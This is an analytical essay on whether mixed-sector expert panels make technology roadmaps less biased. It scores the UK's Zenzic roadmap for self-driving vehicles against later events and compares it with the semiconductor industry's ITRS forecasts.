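Participants from different sectors may share some biases. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* (2016) examines the desirability bias, the tendency to think an event more likely because one wants it to happen. People who volunteer for a roadmap are often enthusiastic about the technology, whatever their sector. An official who has spent three years preparing a driverless bus trial may want it to succeed as much as the developer does.

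Few people have checked this kind of work against outcomes. Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019), in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, explain that such comparisons are usually very difficult. They were able to make one five years after a foresight exercise on medical devices, and found both false positives and false negatives, which they attribute to the experts' cognitive and motivational biases.

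Defenders of the argument can best reply by claiming only that a mixed panel is less biased than developers alone. Organisers rarely know in advance which sector will be most accurate, or even whether the sectors will differ, and Nemet and colleagues recommend a varied panel for that reason. If developers are usually the most optimistic participants, adding people from other sectors will usually move the forecast date in the right direction, even if it doesn't move far enough. These points give much less support to the stronger claims that a mixed panel is unbiased or that it is more accurate than the best single sector.

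Organisers can also look for people who would prefer a late date for driverless buses. A bus drivers' union is an obvious choice, and a company that sells ordinary buses might be another. Their forecasts may be no more accurate than the developers', but they are more likely to be too late than too early.

### Saying what one believes

A developer may give the workshop its public launch target instead of the date its engineers expect. Contributors who know the forecasts will be averaged may also be tempted to exaggerate, because they can work out how far to go. Suppose the person who said 2034 in the example above wants the roadmap to show 2034. If the other four forecasts stay the same, saying 2049 will move the mean from 2031 to 2034.

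Exaggerations from different sectors cancel out in the average only if they are balanced. If a developer gives a date five years earlier than it believes, and a union gives one five years later, the mean does not change. But the two exaggerations may not be equal. A developer that is raising money may have much more to gain from an early date than the union has from a late one, and it may send more people.

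Personal stakes could also reduce the diversity that a mixed panel is supposed to supply. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* links such stakes to people following one another.

Anonymity and scoring can reduce misreporting, but they do not fix wishful thinking, because people who have persuaded themselves that the buses will come by 2030 will say so honestly.

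### What discussion does to a group's forecasts

Lorenz and colleagues ran an experiment to see whether even mild social influence could spoil a group's estimates. They divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. On two of the questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, on two they saw the group's average from the previous round, and on two they saw everyone's answers. The experimenters paid them only for accuracy, so nobody gained by misleading the others.

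When the students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. The experimenters measured this by, in effect, counting the estimates above the truth and those below it, and taking the smaller count, which can be at most six in a group of 12. That count was about one lower when students saw other people's answers. The students also became more confident.

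The same thing could happen to the five bus forecasters. If each moved halfway towards the mean of 2031, their range would shrink from 2026–2037 to 2028.5–2034, while the mean stayed the same. If the service started in 2027, the narrower range would exclude the right answer, which the original range included. A minister who saw only the second set of forecasts would reasonably, but wrongly, rule out 2027.

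Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, pointed out that the students' own answers had improved, and suggested that their extra confidence accompanied this improvement. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, replied that the improvement follows arithmetically, because the average individual error must fall if the group's error stays the same and its diversity falls. They also noted that the students stated their confidence before learning how much they had earned.

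The halfway example shows how both can be right. If the service starts in 2030, the average squared error of the contributors' forecasts falls from 18.2 to 5.3 after everyone moves, but the mean is still off by one year. Someone who reads only the combined date gains nothing from the discussion, and may take the new agreement as a sign that the date is reliable.

The outcome is worse if the group starts with a strong bias. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that people tend to move towards the most common answers, so they can end up agreeing closely on a value far from the truth.

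In later, more encouraging experiments, Becker and Brackbill found that influence reliably improved a group's estimates in decentralised networks, where everyone has an equal voice. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* reports that accuracy suffered in centralised networks, where some people have more influence than others.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that neither centralised nor decentralised networks are always better. They suggest that groups do better when nobody dominates if the initial estimates include no extreme values, but that more centralised influence can help if a few people give extremely high answers.

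Suppose, for example, that five people forecast 2030, 2031, 2032, 2033 and 2084, and the event comes in 2032. The mean is 2042, ten years too late, because of one forecast. If one member, chosen at random, dominates the discussion, the group's date might become a weighted average of that person's forecast (one third) and the mean (two thirds). Four times out of five, the dominant member is one of the first four, and the group's date moves to 2038 or 2039. One time in five, it is the person who forecast 2084, and the date moves to 2056. In this example, a dominant member usually improves the result, though organisers could do better by taking the median, which is 2032.

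The Zurich students exchanged only numbers, but contributors to a roadmap can also exchange reasons. Almaatouq and colleagues mention follow-up work on why open discussion only sometimes works better than exchanging numbers.

Rowe and Wright (2001) write in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* that the average of a Delphi's last round becomes the group's judgement. Anonymity does not make the answers in that average independent. The Zurich students were also anonymous, and those who saw only the group's average were in much the same position as panelists in a Delphi who don't share their reasons. Organisers who want to know whether their panel learned something or merely converged should ask people why they changed their answers, and publish the first-round dates beside the last-round dates.

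*Social Influence Strengthens Crowd Wisdom Under Voting* found in a computer simulation that social influence helped groups that voted between options instead of averaging numbers. Discussion may therefore do less damage when a workshop is choosing milestones than when it is estimating their dates.

### The choice of average

The Zurich experiment also shows how badly the ordinary mean can perform. Switzerland registered 198 murders in 2006. The median of the students' first estimates was 170, but the mean was 838 because a few of them guessed far too high. Across all the questions, the mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21.3% of cases. When Lorenz and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the estimates, which gives much less weight to huge numbers, the result was closer in 77.1% of cases.

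This is consistent with the formula. A few enormous errors greatly raised the average squared error, so the mean could have a smaller squared error than that average and still be less accurate than most of the students.

Forecast dates are often skewed, because a forecast can't be earlier than the present but may be as late as 2090 or even "never". Such answers have little effect on the median, though it has weaknesses, as does every rule for combining answers. The organisers choose the rule and can test several on the same answers, so the premise about the rule is easier to satisfy than those about contributors' knowledge and honesty.

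### Diverse groups and able groups

Supporters of mixed panels sometimes make the stronger claim that a diverse group can outperform a group of the most able individuals. The claim comes from a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that the theorem applies to a certain class of search problems, in which solvers search a set of possible solutions for the best one.

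*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes a version of Hong and Page's model in which the possible solutions lie on a circle and each has a value. Solvers search clockwise, each using their own set of step lengths. One might check the solutions three and seven places ahead, and another those two and five places ahead. When the first solver can find nothing better, the second starts from that point and may find an improvement two places ahead. The group stops when nobody can improve the solution. In Hong and Page's simulations, the best individual solvers tended to search in similar ways and get stuck in the same places, so a more varied group of average solvers could do better.

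The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem assumes most of what it proves. One assumption is that wherever a solver gets stuck short of the best solution, somebody in the population can find an improvement. A large enough random group will then contain everyone it needs and always find the best solution. The group of the most able solvers consists in effect of copies of one solver, who sometimes gets stuck. Thompson argued that the random group's better performance is therefore trivial and is little evidence of how real teams perform.

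Experiments with people have given mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises work by Krause and colleagues, who confirmed the prediction when participants estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem.

The theorem is also hard to apply to dates, because Hong and Page's solvers can see at once whether a new solution is better than the old one, while people forecasting when a bus service will start cannot check whether 2034 is a better forecast than 2031 until it does. The model fits the search for dependencies somewhat better. If a city official points out that a local exemption would let the buses run before parliament changes the law, the others can look up the rules and correct the chart. A mixed group may therefore be better at identifying dependencies even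 if its members are no better at forecasting the date.

### Accuracy and legitimacy

Organisers may also invite several sectors for an ethical reason, which is that the people a technology will affect should have a say in it. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that confusing ethical reasons for diversity with knowledge-related ones can lead to unjustified conclusions. One such conclusion would be that a roadmap's dates are reliable because everyone affected took part.

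Involving several sectors can make a roadmap legitimate without making its forecast accurate. Suppose drivers, passengers, operators and councils all help to write a roadmap for driverless buses. The organisers answer every objection in public, and everyone accepts the process as fair. The roadmap forecasts that the buses will arrive in 2032, but they arrive in 2040. Five superforecasters working in private might have said 2040, but the drivers would then have had no say in a plan that could cost them their jobs.

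Accuracy and legitimacy can require different choices. To get an accurate forecast, organisers might give most weight to three insurers who know how long approval takes and none to passengers, but passengers matter a great deal for legitimacy. A contributor with a poor forecasting record should perhaps lose influence over the date, but not over whether the buses should run at all. It would help to ask "When do you expect this?" and "Do you want this?" as separate questions and to print the answers separately.

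Openness can also conflict with independence. Lorenz and colleagues write that a loss of diversity "appears to be a necessary byproduct of transparent decision-making processes", because people who can see one another's views adjust their own. Organisers can reduce this effect by collecting forecasts privately and publishing them afterwards, but contributors to the next edition will have read the earlier ones.

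Some organisers aim partly to bring people's views together. The Austrian Delphi was a "decision Delphi", designed for fields in which the future depends on many uncoordinated decisions. It was meant partly to make participants' expectations visible and help them coordinate. Its organisers counted involving so many people as a result in itself, and the Austrian Academy of Sciences credits the programme with influencing public support for cleaner production and food companies. These results could be worthwhile even if the experts' forecasts were wrong, but agreement that helps people coordinate is not independent evidence that they have the right date.

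A long list of contributors doesn't guarantee that a roadmap is legitimate. Cremer and Whittlestone distinguish real participation from consultations that use the public to help legitimise a technology whose promoters have already made their decision. If a ministry orders driverless buses before the first workshop, for example, the drivers' union can't influence the decision and probably can't influence the date. Readers who see the union's name on the roadmap's cover may still think it agreed to both, unless the organisers let it publish its dissent.

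## Scoring a roadmap: the UK plan for self-driving vehicles

*Mapping the future of mobility* (Makwana, 2019), the slides for a talk about the UK's roadmap for self-driving vehicles, claimed that "Cross-ecosystem contribution means an unbiased view of the future". *Future of Mobility* (Talbot, 2020) repeated the sentence two months later. The "ecosystem" consisted of the companies, public bodies and universities working on the technology. Seven of the roadmap's ten major milestones have now fallen due, so outsiders can compare the dates with events. How accurate the roadmap appears depends partly on the choice of measure, and even more on how one interprets the milestones.

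### Hits, misses and slippage

The simplest measure is the share of milestones reached by their forecast date, but contributors could inflate it by choosing late dates. If they dated every milestone 2060, they would probably score close to 100%, but their forecasts would not help a city plan its bus network.

Average slippage catches this, provided the scorer keeps the plus and minus signs. Here are two invented roadmaps with four milestones each:

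| | Slippage in years | On time | Average slippage | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap A | −4, −1, +1, +4 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 2.5 years |
| Roadmap B | 0, +2, +3, +5 | 1 of 4 | +2.5 years | 2.5 years |

The dates on both are out by 2.5 years on average, but only B is biased towards early dates.

Counting only completed milestones understates a roadmap's delays, because it leaves out the longest ones. Suppose five milestones were due in 2025. One was completed in 2025, two were completed in 2026, and two were still incomplete at the end of 2026. The three completed milestones have an average slippage of 0.7 years. If the other two are completed in 2030 and 2035, the average for all five will be 3.4 years. A better method is to record each missing milestone as "at least +2" and report the median, which in this example is +1 however late the last two are.

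The scorer should wait until a milestone's date has passed before scoring it. If a milestone is reached early, the scorer should list it separately, since otherwise the record will include milestones reached late but none reached early.

### Scoring probabilities

If contributors gave probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score. For each milestone, take the probability $p_i$ that it would happen by the stated date, subtract the outcome $o_i$ (1 if it happened, 0 if not), and square the result. The score is the average:

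$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$$

A score of zero is perfect and a score of one is the worst possible. Suppose a panel gave three milestones probabilities of 90%, 60% and 20%, and only the first happened. The score is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.14.

That number means little without a baseline, a forecast that takes no expertise. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. If 30% of the milestones in earlier editions had arrived on time, another baseline would be to forecast 30% every time, which here would score 0.22. The panel beat both baselines. For dates without probabilities, a baseline might be that nothing will arrive on time, or that every milestone will slip as much as similar ones did before. The scorer should choose the baseline before looking at the outcomes, because it is easy to invent a simple rule that would have worked in hindsight.

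### Testing whether the mix of sectors helped

A good score doesn't show that the mix of sectors produced it. One way to look into this is to recompute the forecast without each sector in turn. Suppose the driverless buses reach their tenth city in 2032. Developers had privately said 2027, regulators 2029, insurers 2031 and city councils 2033, and the organisers counted the four sectors equally:

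| Sector removed | Combined date | Years too early |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2030 | 2 |
| Developers | 2031 | 1 |
| Regulators | 2030.3 | 1.7 |
| Insurers | 2029.7 | 2.3 |
| City councils | 2029 | 3 |

The developers' answers made the combined date less accurate, and the councils' answers made it more accurate. But any sector that habitually gives late dates will look accurate when an event comes late, so a test of which sectors forecast well needs many milestones, including some that arrived early. It also needs dates that people gave before they talked to each other, because removing the developers' answers after a workshop doesn't remove their influence on everyone else's.

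Randomly assigning developers to panels would give stronger evidence of whether mixing sectors reduces bias. Suppose organisers recruit 80 developers and 40 people from other sectors. They randomly assign 40 developers to five panels of eight, and the other 40 to ten panels that each have four developers and four non-developers. The developers in the two kinds of panel are then alike on average. All 15 panels date the same milestones with the same information, and the organisers use the same rule to combine the answers. If the mixed panels are less biased by more than chance would explain, the mix is the likely reason. Comparing them with a few panels of superforecasters would show whether assembling the mix was worth the effort.

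Zenzic, which made the UK roadmap, published a single year for each major milestone, with no probabilities and no breakdown by sector. Outsiders can therefore measure slippage but cannot run either of these tests.

### How Zenzic made the roadmap

Government and industry created Zenzic, which convened the roadmap, to speed up self-driving in the UK, and it channelled £200 million of investment into the field. It therefore had strong reason to hope for early dates.

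Zenzic launched the roadmap in September 2019, after six months of workshops, interviews and research. Its short overview, *UK Connected and Automated Mobility Roadmap* (2019), reports more than 250 contributors from over 150 organisations. They included chief executives, technology chiefs and engineering leads, according to the road-safety organisation RoadSafe. The overview labels 12 groups, including car companies, start-ups, telecoms, highways authorities, charities and parking. It has no label for insurers or trade unions, though some may have taken part.

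According to Talbot's slides, the roadmap built on 13 earlier "foundational" roadmaps, and according to Makwana's, government principles and priorities underlay its vision for 2030. Both sets of slides also include a forecast from the car makers' trade association that the technology would prevent 47,000 serious accidents by 2030. If the earlier roadmaps were too optimistic, a varied group that started from them could easily have picked up the same bias.

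The roadmap had more than 500 milestones and about 600 links between them, under four themes: society and people, vehicles, infrastructure, and services. Six "golden threads" each followed linked milestones on one subject: cyber resilience, legislation and regulation, safety, services, public acceptability, or infrastructure. The cyber thread was the longest, with 291 milestones, but Zenzic's launch announcement, *UK Roadmap shows how you could be riding in self-driving vehicles* (2019), names regulations, standards and legislation as the most critical enablers.

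The announcement also says that the threads "accelerate progress by almost 50 years". This figure assumes that each activity would otherwise start only after the previous one had finished, which would take until 2079 instead of 2030. Nobody would run a national programme that way. The end date depends on the longest chain of required steps, so a delay anywhere on that chain delays the end, and speeding up other steps does not bring it forward.

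### The ten major milestones

The table gives two scores for each major milestone, one based on a loose reading of its wording and one on a strict reading. Slippage is in calendar years. "At least" means the milestone had still not been met at the latest date with available evidence.

| Milestone | Due | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced trials approval process in place | 2020 | Updated code for trials, 2019: −1 | Applications open for services without a safety driver, 2026: +6 |
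| Testbed UK live | 2020 | On time | On time |
| Data sharing agreements in place | 2021 | No way to settle it | Still missing in 2023: at least +2 |
| First commercial pilot deployment | 2021 | Public bus route with staff aboard, 2023: +2 | Paid service with no driver, missing in November 2026: at least +5 |
| Nationwide licensing approach for services | 2024 | Act of Parliament, 2024: on time | Permit rules in force, 2026: +2 |
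| UK-wide virtual environments for testing | 2024 | No way to settle it | No way to settle it |
| National vehicle approval scheme in place | 2025 | Case-by-case approval for pilots, 2026: +1 | Permanent scheme still to come: at least +1 |
| Safety vehicle connectivity | 2027 | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Roadside signage no longer needed | 2027 | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Automated services preferable in contracts | 2028 | Not yet due | Not yet due |

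Five milestones have a score on both readings. On the loose reading, three of the five arrived on time or early, and the average slippage is 0.4 years. On the strict reading, only the testbed arrived on time, and the average slippage is at least 2.8 years. A baseline forecast that nothing would arrive on time would have been right about two of the five on the loose reading and four on the strict one, so whether the roadmap beat the baseline depends on the reading.

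No milestone came early on the strict reading, and only the trials code did on the loose one. That fits a bias towards predicting dates that are too early, but there are only five cases, and three of them depended on the same programme of legislation, so one slow law could have made all three late. The pandemic was another shared cause of delay. At the launch of the 2020 update, Zenzic's head of technology said the pandemic had interfered with testing, according to Highways News' *Zenzic updates its UK CAM roadmap*.

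The testbed was the safest entry because testing sites were already operating when the contributors included it. Talbot was promoting the network in January 2020. The signage milestone will almost certainly fail, since people will still be driving ordinary cars in 2027 and will need the signs.

### What counts as a commercial pilot

The score for the 2021 milestone, "First commercial pilot deployment of CAM" (connected and automated mobility), depends heavily on how its wording is interpreted. Starship's small robots were already delivering groceries commercially in Milton Keynes in 2018. Zenzic's later definition of the field includes delivery robots, so on the loosest reading, Starship had met the milestone before it was written.

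A public bus is closer to what most readers would expect. Talbot promised in the slides that five automated buses would run between Edinburgh and Fife from 2020, carrying up to 10,000 passengers a week. Stagecoach opened the route in May 2023 with two members of staff on each bus, and closed it in early 2025 because too few people used it. The service had government funding, so it is debatable whether it was commercial.

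The ride-hailing company Uber and the British developer Wayve began London's first paid rides in self-driving cars on 3 September 2026. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, counted 12 of these cars on an app that also had 45,000 licensed drivers. Each car had a driver in the front seat. By the end of September, Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, had approved modifications for up to 15 cars, and the cars still had drivers on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

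Under the government's current definition, these rides are not a pilot. *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the official guidance for applicants, reserves "piloting" for vehicles without a safety driver and calls everything else "trialling". It would be unfair to apply a 2026 definition to a roadmap written in 2019, but the roadmap would have been clear if it had included the words "with nobody in the driver's seat" or "with or without a driver".

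### Licensing and approval

Whether the 2024 milestone was met depends on how "approach" is read. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law on 20 May that year and set out how Britain would license automated services, which could count as meeting the milestone on a generous reading. But operators could not yet use the licensing system. The permit rules for passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, and applications for the pilot scheme opened a week later, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

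"Nationwide" is also hard to score, because the scheme covers England, Scotland and Wales but not Northern Ireland, and a taxi-style service needs the consent of the local licensing authority. The London Assembly's transport committee regards the current permits as an interim arrangement for small trials. Anyone who wanted to score the roadmap against the permanent system would have to wait until at least 2027.

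The vehicle approval milestone is easier to score because Zenzic described it in more detail. The launch announcement describes "a UK-wide approval process for high volumes of self-driving vehicles". In 2026 the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a much smaller process, which assesses particular vehicles for a Vehicle Special Order that allows them on the road for a pilot. According to *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*, a government page from February 2025, officials were still developing the permanent approval process and aimed to implement the Act in 2027. By July 2026 they had not published their response to the evidence collected on vehicle approval. If they finish in 2027, the process will be two years late, a fairly small error for a forecast made six years ahead.

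### Goals, predictions and missing probabilities

The scoring above treats the roadmap's dates as predictions, but they were partly goals. Zenzic's overview describes "a common goal, a vision of the future" for the contributors to work towards. If they chose 2025 for vehicle approval to press the government to act, we can learn little about their judgement from the delay. Zenzic's programme director later credited the roadmap's common vision with part of the UK's progress, but he was not a neutral judge, and nobody knows what would have happened without the roadmap.

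The missing probabilities are just as serious, because the scorer has to supply them and the result depends on which ones they choose. Reading each printed year as a certainty gives a Brier score of 0.4 on the loose reading and 0.8 on the strict one, both worse than assigning 50% to everything. But if the contributors meant each year as an even chance, the score is 0.25 whatever happened.

In one passage of the launch announcement, Zenzic "predicts" that 2025 will be when the UK moves from trials and development to scaling up. After that it expected more commercial passenger services to emerge, thanks partly to "a tidal change in desirability in the public eye". That didn't happen. A fleet of 12 to 15 supervised cars in late 2026 is still a trial. The lawyer Carter reports that a government funding round in 2026 went to feasibility studies, which are meant to help companies decide whether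 to invest. More Londoners opposed automated passenger vehicles than supported them (42% to 29%) in a June 2026 YouGov survey, according to EconoTimes.

This clear miss does not show whether mixing sectors helps, because no panel of developers alone dated the same milestones in the same workshops for comparison. The forecast might have been much worse without the regulators and local authorities. The ten major milestones are also a small and possibly unrepresentative selection from more than 500, because organisers tend to put the most ambitious ones on the front page.

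### Which links held

The roadmap can be right about which steps depend on others even where its dates are wrong. Its most important dependency, that the law must come before the service, held for driverless services. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) lists the requirements for a company as approval and registration of the vehicle, the Special Order, a place on an official list of automated vehicles, and a passenger permit. Nobody could apply for the pilot scheme before May 2026.

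The law was only one of several routes to running a supervised service. TfL licensed the Wayve cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, the same category as minicabs. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that this older route requires a licensed driver who stays legally responsible throughout the journey. A company that could accept that condition could operate without using the new permit rules.

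The contributors predicted that the first commercial pilot would come in 2021, three years before national licensing. If the pilot means paid taxi rides, it came two years after the Act instead. Only the Scottish bus came before the Act, as the contributors had predicted for the pilot.

Although the permit rules were in force, no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London by 4 September. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that the government can't issue a permit for the city without TfL's consent, and that TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide but given no date. Anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that TfL was to blame for the delay. Kersley, after two weeks of interviews, also blames the limits of the technology, infighting at TfL and politics at City Hall. Popa considers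 the reason for the driver "legal rather than technical", which explains why cars on the private hire route need drivers, but not why no operator had got further on the permit route.

Some contributors had anticipated the local problem. The overview includes an entry for local codes of conduct and advice to the government that licensing must work "nationally and locally". But none of the ten major milestones mentions local consent, so a reader who looked only at those would have missed the problem.

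The other links are harder to judge. Cyber security is now a legal requirement, since the Vehicle Certification Agency assesses it before a pilot can begin. A small service evidently did not need connectivity between vehicles, because London's rides began while Zenzic still listed that connectivity for the future. It may matter more with thousands of vehicles on the road.

Technology alone doesn't explain the British dates. The London Assembly notes that several American and Chinese cities already have fully driverless passenger services, while Europe has none. Its members doubt that safety results from American streets apply to London's, an example of how a capability that exists in one place still needs permission in another.

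### How the roadmap changed

Zenzic published a progress update in 2020. By then more than 200 organisations and 300 people had taken part, and Zenzic counted 117 "CAM Creators", organisations carrying out work on the roadmap, and over 250 milestones "in action". The number of milestones in action measures activity but doesn't show whether the work was on schedule, because a milestone can be in action for ten years.

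In 2023 Zenzic rebuilt the roadmap and moved its horizon from 2030 to 2035. In *The UK Connected and Automated Mobility Roadmap to 2035*, Naik and McKinney (2023) criticise the earlier milestones for describing activities and deliverables. They write that the focus had been on technology and systems, without a clear link to any economic, environmental or social need. Zenzic then used workshops with eight groups to reorganise the roadmap into the usual layers of why, what and how. Insurers and lawyers now formed one of the groups, though greater engagement with the insurance industry was still listed as a task.

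Their criticism concerns the purpose of the milestones and doesn't address whether they were met on time. The executive summary gives no count of those met or missed. That was a lost opportunity, because the people who set the dates were well placed to explain which milestones were late and why.

The 2023 edition replaces single years with periods: 2023–26, 2027–30, and 2031 onwards. The first period includes primary legislation, which the 2024 Act delivered well before the period ended, and commercial pilots of public transport and personal vehicles. Wider periods reflect uncertainty better, but they also make forecasts easier to get right, so a better score for this edition wouldn't necessarily mean better judgement.

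One can also measure how fast an expected date moves back. In September 2019 the contributors expected national vehicle approval in 2025, about six years ahead. In March 2023 Naik and McKinney expected the detailed regulations for commercial services in 2027–30, four to seven years ahead. The two events are not quite the same, but in three and a half years the legal framework had come at most about two years closer, and possibly no closer. Naik and McKinney's document still mentions the "target of having effective regulations by 2025". That target and the forecast a few pages away very much appear to be for roughly the same thing.

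Zenzic's *UK Connected and Automated Mobility Roadmap to 2035*, published in June 2025, is even more cautious. It describes the opportunities for the technology, based on two workshops, interviews and a review of earlier work. Its timelines run from 2025 to 2035 but are only "indicative", and it acknowledges uncertainty about when self-driving vehicles will be commercially available. The timelines draw on four existing roadmaps, including Zenzic's own from 2023, so their agreement with that one is not independent evidence. It also repeats the 2019 forecast that 47,000 accidents would be prevented by 2030, although less than half the forecast period remained and no driverless service was running yet.

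### What ministers and companies said on their own

If mixing sectors makes dates less biased, the 2019 roadmap should have done better than companies and ministers speaking for themselves. Several of them gave dates at about the same time:

| Who | Year of statement | Event | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 2016 | Ride-hailing car with no steering wheel | 2021 | Ford never launched it |
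| General Motors | 2017 | Robotaxis in big American cities | 2019 | Paid driverless rides in San Francisco, 2022: +3 |
| Addison Lee, a London taxi firm, with the developer Oxbotica | 2018 | Self-driving taxis in London | 2021 | Supervised rides by other companies, 2026: +5 |
| UK government | 2019 | Fully self-driving vehicles on UK roads | 2021 | No driverless passenger service by November 2026: at least +5 |
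| Tesla | 2019 | A million robotaxis | 2020 | First small service, with a monitor aboard, 2025 |

More than 150 organisations contributed to the roadmap, which also put the first commercial pilot in 2021, the year the government and a taxi firm had given. They may all have made the same estimate, or the contributors may have simply adopted the official target. The roadmap's milestone was less demanding, though, because a pilot can have a driver aboard. The scale was also much smaller, as Zenzic hoped for thousands of vehicles in Britain by 2030, while Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had expected a million within a year or so.

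Ministers continued to give dates. In 2022 the government envisaged deployments beginning by 2025. *Driverless cars arrival on UK roads delayed until 2027* (Moran, 2025) reports that the last Conservative government had projected 2026 and that its Labour successor moved this to 2027. In June 2025 the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, brought small driverless pilots forward to spring 2026, but London had none by the end of that spring. The predicted events differ slightly, but the main date given in 2019, 2022 and 2025 was two or three years away each time. A forecast of "not within three years" made in 2019 or 2022 would have been right about driverless services.

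Compared with these dates, the roadmap looks moderately good, especially on the loose reading. But the table is not a fair sample of developers, because people remember Ford's and Tesla's dates for being so wrong. Waymo, Google's sister company, said it would start a commercial service in Phoenix in 2018 and did so that December, with safety drivers. It opened driverless rides to the public there in 2020. The companies in the table were also talking to investors and customers, so their dates are poor evidence of what their engineers believed. A better comparison would be with the dates that car company engineers would have given privately in 2019. Zenzic had engineering leads in its workshops that year and could have asked them.

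## What the record of roadmaps and expert panels in other technologies shows

Five scoreable milestones from one British roadmap are a small sample. Computer chip makers maintained a joint roadmap for more than 20 years and revised it publicly, and many of its dates have long since passed. Researchers have also checked old forecasts of energy costs, military equipment and other technologies against what happened.

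### How the chip industry set its targets

In the early 1980s American chip makers were losing their technological lead to Japanese companies, which overtook them in market share by the middle of the decade. Irei's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* describes how the American industry association responded by setting up shared research in 1982 and organising a joint roadmap in 1992. The association published national editions in 1994 and 1997. In 1998 it invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to take part, which led to the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Contributors rewrote the ITRS every two years and updated its tables in the years between.

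About 1,000 people contributed to the semiconductor roadmap, and 73% of the contributors to the 2005 edition came from industry. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition* had 17 working groups, with members from chip makers, their suppliers, government research organisations and universities. Suppliers were more common in the groups on manufacturing, and researchers were more common in the group on experimental devices. A committee with two to four members from each region made the final decisions. The contributors came from many organisations and countries, but nearly all of them worked on chips in some way.

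They set the targets in four steps:

1. They agreed on a pace. In 1994 this was four times as many bits on a memory chip every three years, continued for 15 years.
2. They worked out the sizes this required. If the smallest features on a chip shrink to 0.7 times their previous length and width, about twice as many fit in the same area, because 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly 0.5. Larger chips and better designs had to supply the rest.
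3. Each working group listed what its own field would have to deliver by each date, such as how fine a pattern the printing machines must produce.
4. The groups coloured each target by readiness: white if manufacturers already had a solution, yellow if they knew of one, and red if nobody did. People called a block of red cells the "red brick wall".

The colours helped readers to tell predictions from hopes. The foreword to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* states that the document "predicts the main trends" for 15 years. The 2013 edition makes a weaker claim, describing the roadmap as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should focus. It allows forecasts based on targets with a known solution, but describes the red numbers as warnings only. Few other roadmaps mark this clearly which dates readers can rely on.

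### Small features came early

The 1994 edition gave a year in which manufacturers would first ship memory chips with features of each size. Irei also lists when microprocessors with roughly those features came out:

| Smallest feature | 1994 target | Microprocessors | Slippage in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nanometres | 1995 | 1995 | 0 |
| 250 | 1998 | 1998 | 0 |
| 180 | 2001 | 1999 | −2 |
| 130 | 2004 | 2001 | −3 |
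| 100 (in practice 90) | 2007 | 2004 | −3 |
| 70 (in practice 65) | 2010 | 2006 | −4 |

On average, chip generations arrived two years earlier than forecast, so the contributors were too pessimistic. The comparison is rough because memory chips and microprocessors are different products, but Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* also notes that the industry tended to put new generations into production ahead of the ITRS dates. The ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics & Glossary* (2000) revised the previous year's tables because progress had been so rapid. The comparison cannot extend much past 2006 because the names of later generations gradually stopped matching any measurement on the chip.

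Another way to test the roadmap is to follow one number through its editions. Irei collected the targets for the area of a memory cell, the part of a chip that stores one bit. These were the targets for 2013:

| Edition | Area expected in 2013, in square nanometres | Difference from the 2013 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4,100 | −13% |
| 2003, 2005 and 2007 | 6,100 | +30% |
| 2009 | 3,840 | −18% |
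| 2011 | 3,140 | −33% |
| 2013 | 4,700 | |

The oldest forecast, made 12 years ahead, was the closest, and the one made two years ahead was the worst. This is one row of one table and could easily be luck, but it suggests that experts can overreact to recent news when they revise a forecast. The contributors slowed the forecast pace in 2003 and 2005, sped it up in 2007 and 2009 after a breakthrough, and then had to slow it again. By 2017 the error was larger. The 2011 edition's target for that year was 1,300, while the figure in the roadmap's successor was 2,650.

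In 2001 the target for 2013 was marked red. Engineers met it, or came very close, by radically changing the structure of the transistor, the switch from which chips are built. According to Irei, the industry typically needed 12 to 15 years to find such a breakthrough and prepare it for mass production, so a 15-year roadmap gave researchers just about enough warning.

### Clock speed failed badly

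According to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), ITRS contributors at first predicted a clock speed of 10 gigahertz, or ten billion basic steps per second, for the generation of processors with 45-nanometre features. Those processors came out in 2008 and ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

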